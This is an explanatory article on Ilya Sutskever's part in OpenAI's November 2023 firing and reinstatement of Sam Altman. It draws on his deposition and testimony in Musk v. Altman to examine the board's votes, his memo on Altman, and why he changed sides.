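# Ilya Sutskever's role in OpenAI's November 2023 firing of Sam Altman

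## The board and the vote to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its six directors, had wanted Altman removed, voted for it and gave him the news himself. Three days later Sutskever said he regretted taking part, and Altman had his job back within five days of the firing.

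The lawsuit Musk v. Altman made public a good deal about Sutskever's part in the firing. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman, OpenAI and others over the company's turn towards profit. Sutskever gave a deposition (sworn questioning by lawyers before trial) on 1 October 2025. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and he testified at the trial on 11 May.

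Sutskever had been at OpenAI almost from its start in 2015. He turned down an offer of $6 million a year from Google to join, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Greg Brockman, another co-founder and later OpenAI's president, described himself and Sutskever as "joined at the hip", and Sutskever officiated at Brockman's wedding in the company's offices in 2019. Brockman lost his board seat on the same day as Altman.

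### A board that answered to a mission

OpenAI began as a charity. Its founding certificate, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's attorney general, commits its property to charitable purposes and forbids private gain. The company later worded its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity.

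By 2019 the founders had concluded that this would cost billions of dollars, more than they expected donors to give. Brockman and Sutskever signed the announcement of a new structure to solve the problem (OpenAI, 2019). Most of the staff moved into a new "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Four years later, Sutskever used this arrangement, which he had publicly endorsed, to help remove Altman.

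Investors accepted these terms in writing. Under the April 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC, a holding company for OpenAI's backers, the duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and the members acknowledge that there may never be a profit. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. OpenAI's directors elected one another, so investors could not replace them as shareholders can in an ordinary company. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described the board as "answerable only to itself".

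The directors had the legal right to dismiss anyone, but they depended on outsiders for the company's survival. Three days after the firing, Fortune (2023) pointed out that investors could still withhold future funding and that Microsoft could cut off the computing power on which OpenAI's products ran.

### Six directors and four votes

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six directors. Altman, Brockman (who chaired the board) and Sutskever worked at the company. The other three, known as the independent directors, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at a Georgetown University research centre. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called six "an unusually small number" for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

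Three board members had left during 2023, and nobody had replaced them. They were LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, technology investor Shivon Zilis, and former Republican congressman Will Hurd, as Newsday reported that November.

The departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd cut the board from nine directors to six, and the majority needed to remove a director from five to four. OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 make the serving directors the corporation's "members" as well, and give the members the exclusive right to remove a director, with or without cause. A majority can do this without a meeting by signing a written consent, with no prior notice to the rest. Sutskever and the three independent directors were a majority of the six-member board, but on the nine-member board they would have needed Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd to join them.

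The three independent directors could not have removed Altman on their own, because they held only three of the board's six votes and a tie would have left everyone in place. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote to remove themselves, so the fourth vote had to come from Sutskever. Any one of the four could have stopped the removal by refusing, but Sutskever was the only executive among them and the only one who worked for Altman.

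The bylaws also help explain how the board could surprise its own chairman. A special meeting requires 48 hours' notice to every director if the notice is given by telephone or electronically. Dismissing a chief executive is a matter for the board, which can act without a meeting only if every director agrees in writing. Altman and Brockman would therefore have had to be warned or to consent. But if four members first removed them as directors by written consent, the remaining four were the whole board and could agree unanimously on the rest. This is an inference from the 2016 bylaws, which the members may have amended since. They had probably done so by 2019, when OpenAI listed eight directors, because the 2016 text allows at most seven.

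### "At least a year"

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, reads Sutskever a sentence from a Wall Street Journal article saying he had been waiting for board dynamics that would allow Altman to be replaced. He confirms it. Asked which dynamics, he answers, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He says this happened when several board members left in quick succession, though he could no longer remember who had left or why.

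Eddy then asked Sutskever how long he had been planning to propose the removal. Sutskever replied that "planning" was the wrong word because the removal had not been feasible until then. Asked how long he had been considering it, he said, "At least a year."

The distinction is slight, because a director who wants the chief executive gone and watches the board's membership until the votes are there has something close to a plan, even if he has taken no step to carry it out. Sutskever also said at the trial that he had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

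Press accounts of the trial differ on what Sutskever did in the year before the firing. According to The Star's headline, he collected proof throughout the year. A CNN report carried in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) says he spent months gathering evidence, while Wang reports only that he had had concerns for about a year. The deposition supports the most modest version, that he was considering Altman's removal. It also shows that he had begun considering it by autumn 2022 at the latest, around the time ChatGPT came out, so events in autumn 2023 can't have given him the idea.

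### The approach to Toner, and Toner's article

Sutskever went to Toner first. He said under oath that he had been in contact with her "not too frequently" earlier in 2023, and gave much the same answer about McCauley. Toner gave the same order of events in video evidence reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), saying that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever reaching out to her with his concerns. She also said that the directors had no single reason for the decision, and described "a pattern of behavior" that included resistance to the board's oversight. A director could have formed that last complaint from her own dealings with Altman, so it need not have come from Sutskever.

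Sutskever then talked with all three independent directors, without Altman or Brockman. One of the three, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots, and Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct.

In October 2023, while relations on the board were already poor, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI. When Eddy raised the criticism two years later, Sutskever did not recall it, but he remembered that the article praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. He had found it "a strange thing for her to do" and, for a director of OpenAI, "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had talked with at least Altman about asking her to leave the board, and said of the idea, "At least at one point, I expressed support."

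This admission is awkward because Sutskever voted with Toner in November. He gave no date for it, and his answers don't establish why he said it. It may come from before he confided in her. He may equally have said it to Altman while he was already talking to the others, either because he meant it (he could have thought Toner's article improper and still agreed with her about Altman) or because disagreeing would have revealed that he was talking to them.

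Some observers argued that week that the article had set off the firing: Altman was trying to push Toner out, which would have permanently shifted the board in his favor, and the other directors acted first. The vote counts give this limited support. Altman needed four votes to expel Toner against her will, and with Brockman and Sutskever he had three. Had she resigned, five directors would have remained, and Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could still have removed him with a majority of three. The greater danger to them was that a new director friendly to Altman would fill the empty seat. But electing one would also have taken three votes, and Altman and Brockman had two, so Sutskever's vote would again have been decisive. His support for Toner's departure gave the independent directors some reason to doubt that he would hold firm, and if they did doubt it, they had a motive to act while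 they had his vote. The dispute can explain the haste, but not Sutskever's wish to remove Altman, which he had held for a year.

### 17 November

The directors voted to remove Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and chose Murati as interim chief executive. Around noon California time the next day, Sutskever asked Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race, to join a video call. The board was on the call, and Sutskever read Altman a short statement to the effect that he no longer worked at OpenAI.

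Within half an hour, Sutskever called Brockman in the same way and told him about the removal. Brockman later posted that he had not known the meeting would take place. Microsoft learned of the plan only moments before the board carried it out.

The public announcement followed immediately (OpenAI, 2023). The board said it had concluded, after "a deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, and that it had lost confidence in him. Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his post, reporting to the chief executive. The announcement listed the four remaining directors, Sutskever first, and said that most of the board was independent and that the independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. It gave no example of anything Altman had concealed or misstated. The next morning, O'Brien (2023) reported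 the charge for the Associated Press as the finding of a review.

That afternoon Sutskever defended the decision to the staff and denied that it was a hostile takeover, as some employees saw it. He had a case under the bylaws, which plainly gave the directors the power they had used, but he did not persuade the people he most needed to persuade. Brockman resigned within hours, three senior researchers also resigned, and by Monday nearly the whole company was threatening to leave.

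### "The process was rushed"

Sutskever has criticized how the board carried out the firing. When Eddy asked for his assessment in 2025, he said "the process was rushed" because, he thought, the board was inexperienced "in board matters". She then asked how often Toner and McCauley had turned up in person and how well they knew OpenAI's operations. He answered that they came from time to time and had some familiarity with the operations, though he found it hard to judge. Eddy had an interest in these answers, since the worse the board's procedure looked, the less weight its verdict on her client Altman would carry. But Sutskever repeated the criticism in court seven months later. WIRED reports that he faulted his colleagues for rushing, for their lack of experience and for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good", while standing by his support for the firing.

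Sutskever's description of the process as "rushed" is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which included his name and cited a "deliberative review process." It fits better with his year of waiting, because he spent that year waiting on his own, while the directors' joint discussions, held in secret, took weeks.

Inexperience is a weaker explanation. Within three days of the firing, a second article in Fortune (2023) called the board "fairly small and inexperienced" and described the absence of figures such as Hoffman as a loss. But D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever had all been OpenAI directors since at least March 2019, and D'Angelo was himself a chief executive. The directors may well have lacked practice in dismissing the head of a company whose staff and investors wanted to keep him, and that criticism applies equally to Sutskever.

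Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told the jury that the attempt to remove Altman had been "amateur city". According to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*, he also said he never received "a specific answer" about why the board had fired him. Courthouse News adds that Nadella thought there might have been some "jealousies". Altman testified the next day. He called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal", very public and very painful, and criticised the board's handling of his removal. He attributed the trouble to "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

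Altman and Nadella were both speaking as interested parties. Musk was suing both Altman and Microsoft, and in November 2023 Nadella and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates for a new OpenAI board and vetoed at least two. When Altman spoke of misunderstandings, he was defending himself against the charge of dishonesty as much as commenting on procedure. Nadella's complaint that nobody would explain the decision is more credible, because anyone can check it against the announcement.

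## The memo on Altman and what Sutskever said of it under oath

The directors had a much fuller explanation in writing than the one they gave Nadella. In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever had sent the other three the 52-page memo on Altman and a similar document criticising Brockman. The public knows the Altman memo mainly from lawyers' questions about it at Sutskever's deposition and during his roughly one hour of testimony in court.

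The trial did not settle whether the memo was accurate. On 18 May 2026 the judge dismissed Musk's claims, adopting an advisory jury's finding that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder noted that the jurors answered only questions about the deadline and did not rule on the allegations.

The deposition has more detail than the press coverage of the trial, although the court unsealed only parts of it, as Heath reported in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026). *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* skips from page 132 to 166 and from 169 to 300. Two lawyers asked nearly all the questions. Steven Molo, who represented Musk, wanted to use the memo against Altman, and Eddy, who represented OpenAI, wanted to show how little Sutskever had checked. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, so he had no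 financial reason to make its chief executive look bad.

### How Sutskever put the memo together

Sutskever had told the independent directors what he thought of Altman before they asked him for screenshots. He testified that he was "pretty careful" about what he included and meant to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, and he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before it went to the directors. When Molo asked what action he had considered appropriate, he answered, "Termination." So he wrote the memo to support a conclusion he had already reached.

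This order of events also casts doubt on The Star's report that Sutskever spent a year gathering evidence. He collected the screenshots because the directors asked for them, so that account probably combines his year of thinking with the later collecting.

Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak, a worry he could describe only as "a generalized concern". He said he kept it from Altman because, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He may have been right about Altman, but the secrecy meant that Altman could not answer the charges before the directors voted.

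Much less is publicly known about the Brockman memo. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote it and sent it to the board, and that his lawyers had a copy. At the end of the day's questioning, Molo complained that the lawyers had not handed it over. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, replied that Musk's side had known of it for some time and had never asked for it.

Sources differ on length, probably because there were two memos. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) cites The New Yorker's finding that Sutskever compiled roughly 70 pages of memos about Altman and Brockman. The 52 pages mentioned in the deposition are the Altman memo alone. If both counts are right, the Brockman memo is about 18 pages long.

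The full text of the Altman memo was still confidential when the deposition ended. Agnolucci kept the marked copy and asked for the others back. Musk's lawyers agreed to return theirs, but Eddy kept OpenAI's copy until the two sides could discuss its use. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow, who co-reported The New Yorker's story, still described the memos he had reviewed as "never-before-disclosed". A month later, in the second week of the trial, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) quoted the memo's opening from the deposition, which suggests that the court had not yet released the document. It is unclear whether it did so later.

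### The charges and where they came from

On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He confirmed in 2025 that this had been his view at the time and repeated the charge in court in 2026. The published questions about particular passages cover only about a dozen of the memo's 52 pages, but they reveal the source of many of its claims, usually Murati.

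On the second page, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Altman had supposedly created chaos there, started too many projects and turned people against each other. When Eddy asked for the basis of this claim, Sutskever said he had heard it from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and Lightcap may have heard it from somebody else.

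The claim may still be roughly true. Altman has denied, in public and in depositions, that Y Combinator fired him, and its co-founder Paul Graham has said publicly that he and his colleagues only wanted Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. But several Y Combinator founders and partners have told reporters that the parting was not entirely mutual and that Graham told colleagues Altman had been lying to them. Sutskever had no first-hand knowledge of any of this. He had heard a rumour with some basis and presented it to the board as a precedent.

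The same page contains the claim that Brockman "was essentially fired from Stripe as well". Murati was again Sutskever's only source for the claim about Stripe, a payments company. Sutskever was close to Brockman but did not check the story with him. Asked why not, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me."

Another section is titled "Pitting People Against Each Other". One of its examples is "Daniela versus Mira", meaning Daniela Amodei, who later went to Anthropic, and Murati. Sutskever's source for this was Murati herself. But the passages on the researchers Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki concern disputes he was involved in, so he knew about those more directly and not all of the memo is hearsay.

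Murati was also the focus of the section called "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", in which Sutskever alleged that Altman had retaliated against her for criticising him. It includes screenshots, supplied by Murati, of a review she had written of Altman. According to the section, a colleague, Diane Yoon, attended meetings between Murati and Altman. Sutskever did not speak to Yoon, although she could have given an account that came from neither of them.

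Some written evidence supports Murati here. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of her complaints dated 30 September 2022. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people caused chaos. She also objected that Altman kept changing priorities and took his concerns about her work to others, which undermined the company's leadership. The list may or may not be the review reproduced in the memo. Either way, she wrote it more than a year before the firing, when there was no vacancy at the top for her to gain from, and she apparently gave it to Altman directly. The list supports the charge that Altman undermined his executives much better than it supports the charge of lying. The closest she came to accusing him of lying was telling him that she often heard two conflicting things from him: that some person or team was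 failing, and that he did not really know what was going on.

### What Sutskever did not check

Eddy was an opposing lawyer, but Sutskever's answers were still damaging. He had not spoken to Lightcap, Yoon or Jason Kwon, the company lawyer whose opinion took up a whole section of the memo. He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had followed up. He had also listed Peter Welinder as a witness, and to his knowledge nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder. He did not remember the directors discussing whether to approach any of these people.

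When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said again that it had not occurred to him. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. He did not argue that each extra conversation would have made Altman more likely to find out, though that defence has some merit. Kwon and Lightcap were senior executives who worked closely with Altman, and asking either of them about Altman's honesty could have quickly ended the secret discussions.

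Two years later, Sutskever said this had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". When Eddy asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake, Sutskever would not quite say so. He answered that such knowledge can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation". By that standard, the memo should have started an investigation, but when Sutskever wrote it, he already believed that Altman should go.

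How much this weakens the board's decision depends on how much the other directors relied on Sutskever. They had a good deal to go on besides the memo. According to Field, Toner testified that the directors had their own conversations with Murati and that these were "a significant factor" in the firing. They could therefore question Sutskever's main source themselves, which was better than reading her screenshots but did not give them a second source.

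McCauley's deposition, which Heath excerpts, is more useful on this point. A lawyer put six incidents to her, and she agreed that each had played a part in the decision. She could judge several of them from what she had seen as a director:

- Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had falsely claimed that McCauley herself thought Toner should obviously leave.

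McCauley knew firsthand whether she had said such a thing about Toner. Two more incidents concerned safety reviews of GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Altman had told the board that three enhancements had all received safety approval, and he had failed to disclose a test release in India that went ahead without review. McCauley mentioned screenshots only for the sixth incident, the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. She gave only short answers to a lawyer's list, and Altman disputes the general charge, but her answers show that the case against him did not rest on Sutskever's research alone.

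### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

The GPT-4 Turbo dispute is the best test of the memo, because two people close to the dispute have testified. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was meant to review models for safety before release. Sutskever called his section on the dispute "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". He alleged that Altman told Mira Murati the legal department had decided that GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, did not need to go through the DSB, when Jason Kwon had said something different.

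Sutskever knew very little about this. All the screenshots in the section were Murati's, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had thought at the time that he knew what Altman wanted, but "in hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." Yet when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

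Murati supplied much of the information that Sutskever could not. In a video deposition that the jury watched in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department considered a DSB review of a new model unnecessary. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said, "No." According to Peters, she had gone to Kwon after speaking with Altman and confirmed that their accounts differed. To be safe, she then made sure the model went through the DSB.

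Murati's testimony is much stronger evidence than anything in Sutskever's answers, because she was describing under oath a statement Altman had made to her, and she had checked it at the time with the person best placed to know. Altman's intent is still in doubt. Murati described the difference between the two accounts as "misalignment", and Altman could have misunderstood or oversimplified what his lawyers told him. Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, could say which was more likely, but neither Sutskever's answers nor Murati's include his own version. The model did go through review, so the episode is evidence about Altman's honesty with a senior colleague, not about OpenAI releasing an unchecked model.

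Murati's account is hard to weigh. She agreed with descriptions of Altman as undermining her and pitting executives against each other, but called her criticism "completely management related". She also criticised the board for the firing and said it had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Altman's removal made her interim chief executive, and she now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so she had something to gain from his troubles both then and now. But within three days of the firing, her signature was the first on the employee letter demanding his return. Toner complained that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and had shown no interest in telling her staff what she had told the directors.

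Murati wanted Altman back but did not retract anything she had shared with the board. She told reporters in 2026 that all of it was accurate and that she stood behind it. A person can consistently believe that her boss misled her and that firing him that weekend would wreck the company.

### Altman's answers

Altman denies that he set out to deceive anyone. At the trial, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack his credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Altman called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

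Outside court, Altman has conceded a little more, attributing the criticism to his having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. This explanation fits part of the evidence fairly well. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports Murati's complaint that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Somebody who hates disagreement might do that just to get through a meeting. Colleagues who act on what they are told are still misled, and a board that has to rely on its chief executive's word may not much care about the reason. But Sutskever accused Altman of "lying", which implies that Altman knew what he was doing, and screenshots can seldom prove that.

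People on a call with Altman after the firing recall that when the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception, he said he could not change his personality. One board member took this as an admission that he lied and would keep lying. Altman says he does not remember the exchange but may have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. Because the remark is known only from other people's memories, it is weak evidence.

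### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale later had the chance to check the claims that Sutskever had not. The directors who gave up their seats after Altman's return had asked for an outside investigation, and a special committee of the new board hired the firm to conduct it. WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not a full report. According to the summary, the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety. The firm found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also faulted the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever later made a similar criticism of his own memo.

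Altman's supporters can fairly say that outside lawyers looked at the evidence and did not conclude that he had to go. But the summary contains no ruling on whether he told Murati something false about the DSB, or on any other allegation in the memo. The committee's independence is also open to question. Its two members were Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman had discussed both names with Nadella while negotiating his return, and he proposed in a text message that Taylor handle the investigation. McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor's impartiality because Altman had previously put him forward for the board. She recalled that Taylor had once raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict.

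Sutskever expressed no such doubts. He told Eddy he had no reason to question the independence of Taylor or Summers, and said he had been "too removed" to judge the integrity of the investigation. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell whether WilmerHale asked Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon the questions that Sutskever never asked them.

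## The reversal and the exit from the board

The old board gave in within five days of the firing, and the new board that later hired WilmerHale took over. Sutskever changed sides during those five days, between Sunday night and Monday morning.

Sutskever had misjudged how the staff would react. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Eddy read him another line from the Wall Street Journal article, which said he had expected employees to cheer and was astounded when they did not. He denied expecting cheers, but said he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". When Eddy asked why, he answered, "That's what I thought." The mistake is surprising because he had worked there for nearly eight years. Secrecy may have contributed, since he had discussed removing Altman with very few people and could not find out how the rest would react.

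### The weekend

Sutskever recalled a meeting at which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". He gave no date for the meeting, but The New York Times reported that week that the exchange took place on a video call hours after the firing, with Kwon arguing the executives' side.

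Staff held the remark against Toner, but it has some basis in OpenAI's charter. In 2018 the company promised to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Two years after the meeting, Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which OpenAI's destruction would serve the mission, but "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me." He did not remember how he had reacted to Toner in the meeting.

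At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would quit if they did neither.

Meanwhile the board was talking to Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The Information pointed out that such a deal could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever remembered a call with Anthropic's leaders that included Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person. He said they were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. He could not identify the obstacles but believed they ended the discussions, which he said lasted "extremely briefly".

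Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, and the only reason he gave was "I just didn't want to". In court, he said he was "not excited" about merging with another company. He testified that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that Toner was the most supportive, though he could not definitely remember anyone arguing for a merger.

Toner disputes this. After the transcript came out, she wrote in a social media post, which appears in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, that she had not made the call happen and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. Their accounts of the call conflict less than it seems, because Sutskever had said he didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic made the approach. They do disagree about the directors' support, and the exchange doesn't include D'Angelo's or McCauley's view. Reuters had reported in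 November 2023, citing two people briefed on the matter, that OpenAI's board approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and about a merger, and that he declined both. If that is right, OpenAI's side made the first approach, though not necessarily through Toner.

Eddy tried to suggest a motive for Toner. She had Sutskever confirm, with varying certainty, that Toner once had links to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, as did Holden Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. These connections show at most that Toner moved in the same circles as Anthropic's founders. The merger talks may matter more for understanding Sutskever. They showed him what his fellow directors might do with OpenAI if the staff left, and he disliked it. He changed sides within two days, though he has not named this as a reason.

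### Sunday night and Monday morning

On Sunday 19 November, Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate his return, but the talks failed. That night the board replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, and Toner announced the appointment to the whole company on Slack. According to press reports at the time, Sutskever told staff that Altman would not be coming back. Around midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

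Early on Monday, Sutskever posted on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. He had also signed the employee letter. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he was threatening to quit unless the board, which still included him, resigned.

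The employees wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They demanded that all the current directors resign after appointing two new lead independent directors and reinstating Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave for the new Microsoft group, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Counts of the signatures vary mainly because people kept signing. The first reports on Monday gave about 500 signatures from a staff of some 700. By that evening more than 700 employees had signed, and reporters were putting the staff at about 770. Many later accounts give 738 signatures.

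Sutskever was the twelfth person to sign, and so demanded his own resignation, which is unusual but consistent with regret. It is harder to reconcile what he knew with another passage, in which the signatories complained to the directors that "you have never provided any written evidence" for the allegations against Altman. The staff had received none, but Sutskever had personally given the directors 52 pages of it. In the unsealed parts of the deposition, nobody asks him why he signed that complaint.

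Sutskever could not restore Altman just by changing sides, because the three independent directors could still outvote him. But after Monday morning, the board had no insider willing to defend the firing.

### Why he changed sides

According to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*, Sutskever testified that he acted to save the company: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." Fortune (2026) gives the same reason for his signing the employee letter. Molo had asked a related question in the deposition, about why the board reinstated Altman. Sutskever asked whether Molo meant "why I supported this", and the unsealed pages end before he answers.

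The executives' warnings of destruction don't by themselves explain when Sutskever changed sides, because they had given them before Sunday night, when he was apparently still on the board's side. Overnight, Microsoft gave the staff somewhere to go together, and hundreds of them threatened to leave, which made the destruction the executives had predicted more likely.

He also testified that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know of Microsoft's plan, according to The Star. Calcalist reports that he was also unaware at first of the employee revolt. He must have known of some anger, since he sat through at least one meeting with the executives, but he may not have realized how many people would leave until he saw the letter. The letter mentions Microsoft's offer, so he had reason to know about both by the time he signed it. His account fits the sequence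 of events reasonably well.

The Wall Street Journal reported that week that Greg Brockman's wife, Anna, had also pleaded with Sutskever at OpenAI's offices, in tears, to change his mind. Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding, and her plea probably had some effect. That is consistent with his own explanation, since she was making much the same case as the executives, though he may have found it harder to resist from a friend.

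The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. When the board fired him, OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. Toner gave a different explanation in a 2024 interview. She said employees had heard that the only options were Altman's return on his own terms or the end of OpenAI, and that people were afraid to oppose him.

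All of this helps explain the 700 signatures, but it explains little about why Sutskever signed. To him, staff who left to protect their money would have done as much damage as staff who left out of loyalty. It does raise the possibility that some were bluffing and that the danger that made him give way was smaller than it looked, but he had no safe way to find out.

Molo asked Sutskever whether, on the Saturday after the firing, he had been worried about losing his equity. He answered, "I was not concerned." His lawyer told him not to say what the stake was worth, but at the trial he had to disclose its value, which was about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) describes him as one of OpenAI's largest individual shareholders.

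Those figures are higher than what he stood to lose in 2023. Five billion dollars was about 1% of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation when employees sold shares in October 2025. One percent of the 2023 valuation is roughly $860 million, though his percentage may have been different then. That was still a fortune, and he probably thought about it.

Sutskever's own vote to fire Altman put the stake at risk. This supports his denial less than it seems to, because he had not expected the staff to mind and so may not have seen the risk when he voted. No public evidence contradicts the denial or independently confirms it.

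Molo also asked who was paying Sutskever's lawyers. Sutskever had received no bills and thought OpenAI was "probably" paying, "Because I don't know who else it would be." He denied that anyone at OpenAI had told him to hire them. Companies often cover the legal costs of former directors, so the arrangement is not suspicious in itself. Like the shares, it gave him some reason to avoid hurting OpenAI in court, and a witness in that position might well say that he had acted to save the company. But he also confirmed under oath that he had accused its chief executive of lying, which did little to help OpenAI's defence.

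### Regret without a retraction

In his post of 20 November, Sutskever expressed regret for taking part in "the board's actions" and mentioned harm to OpenAI. He did not say that he had been wrong about Altman, and he wrote nothing about whether Altman had been honest. The employee letter comes closer to a retraction because of its complaint about evidence, but the signatories did not declare the charges false.

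In later testimony, Sutskever criticised the rushed process and his own reliance on second-hand information, but he stood by the firing itself. Toner did not treat his apology as a change of mind either. In May 2024 she said that "all four of us who fired him" had concluded they could not believe what Altman told them, as Fortune (2024) reported. The record therefore shows that Sutskever regretted the consequences and, later, the method, but not that he withdrew the accusations. The Star reports that he voted to reinstate Altman, but he could have done so while still distrusting Altman and thinking him a bad chief executive, if he preferred Altman's return to the collapse of OpenAI.

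### Out of the boardroom, then out of the company

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive, replacing Shear, who had held the job for about two days. The new board would consist of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Of the four directors behind the firing, only D'Angelo kept his seat, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. The staff did not get the resignation of every director, and Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats.

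Altman was generous about Sutskever in public. In a message to staff on 29 November, he called him "a guiding light of the field" and wrote, "I harbor zero ill will towards him." He confirmed that Sutskever was no longer on the board and said they were discussing how he could continue his work at OpenAI. No clear role emerged, and press reports over the following months described Sutskever as largely absent from the office. In December, Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says Ilya Sutskever* that Musk had suggested Sutskever move to one of Musk's companies, xAI or Tesla.

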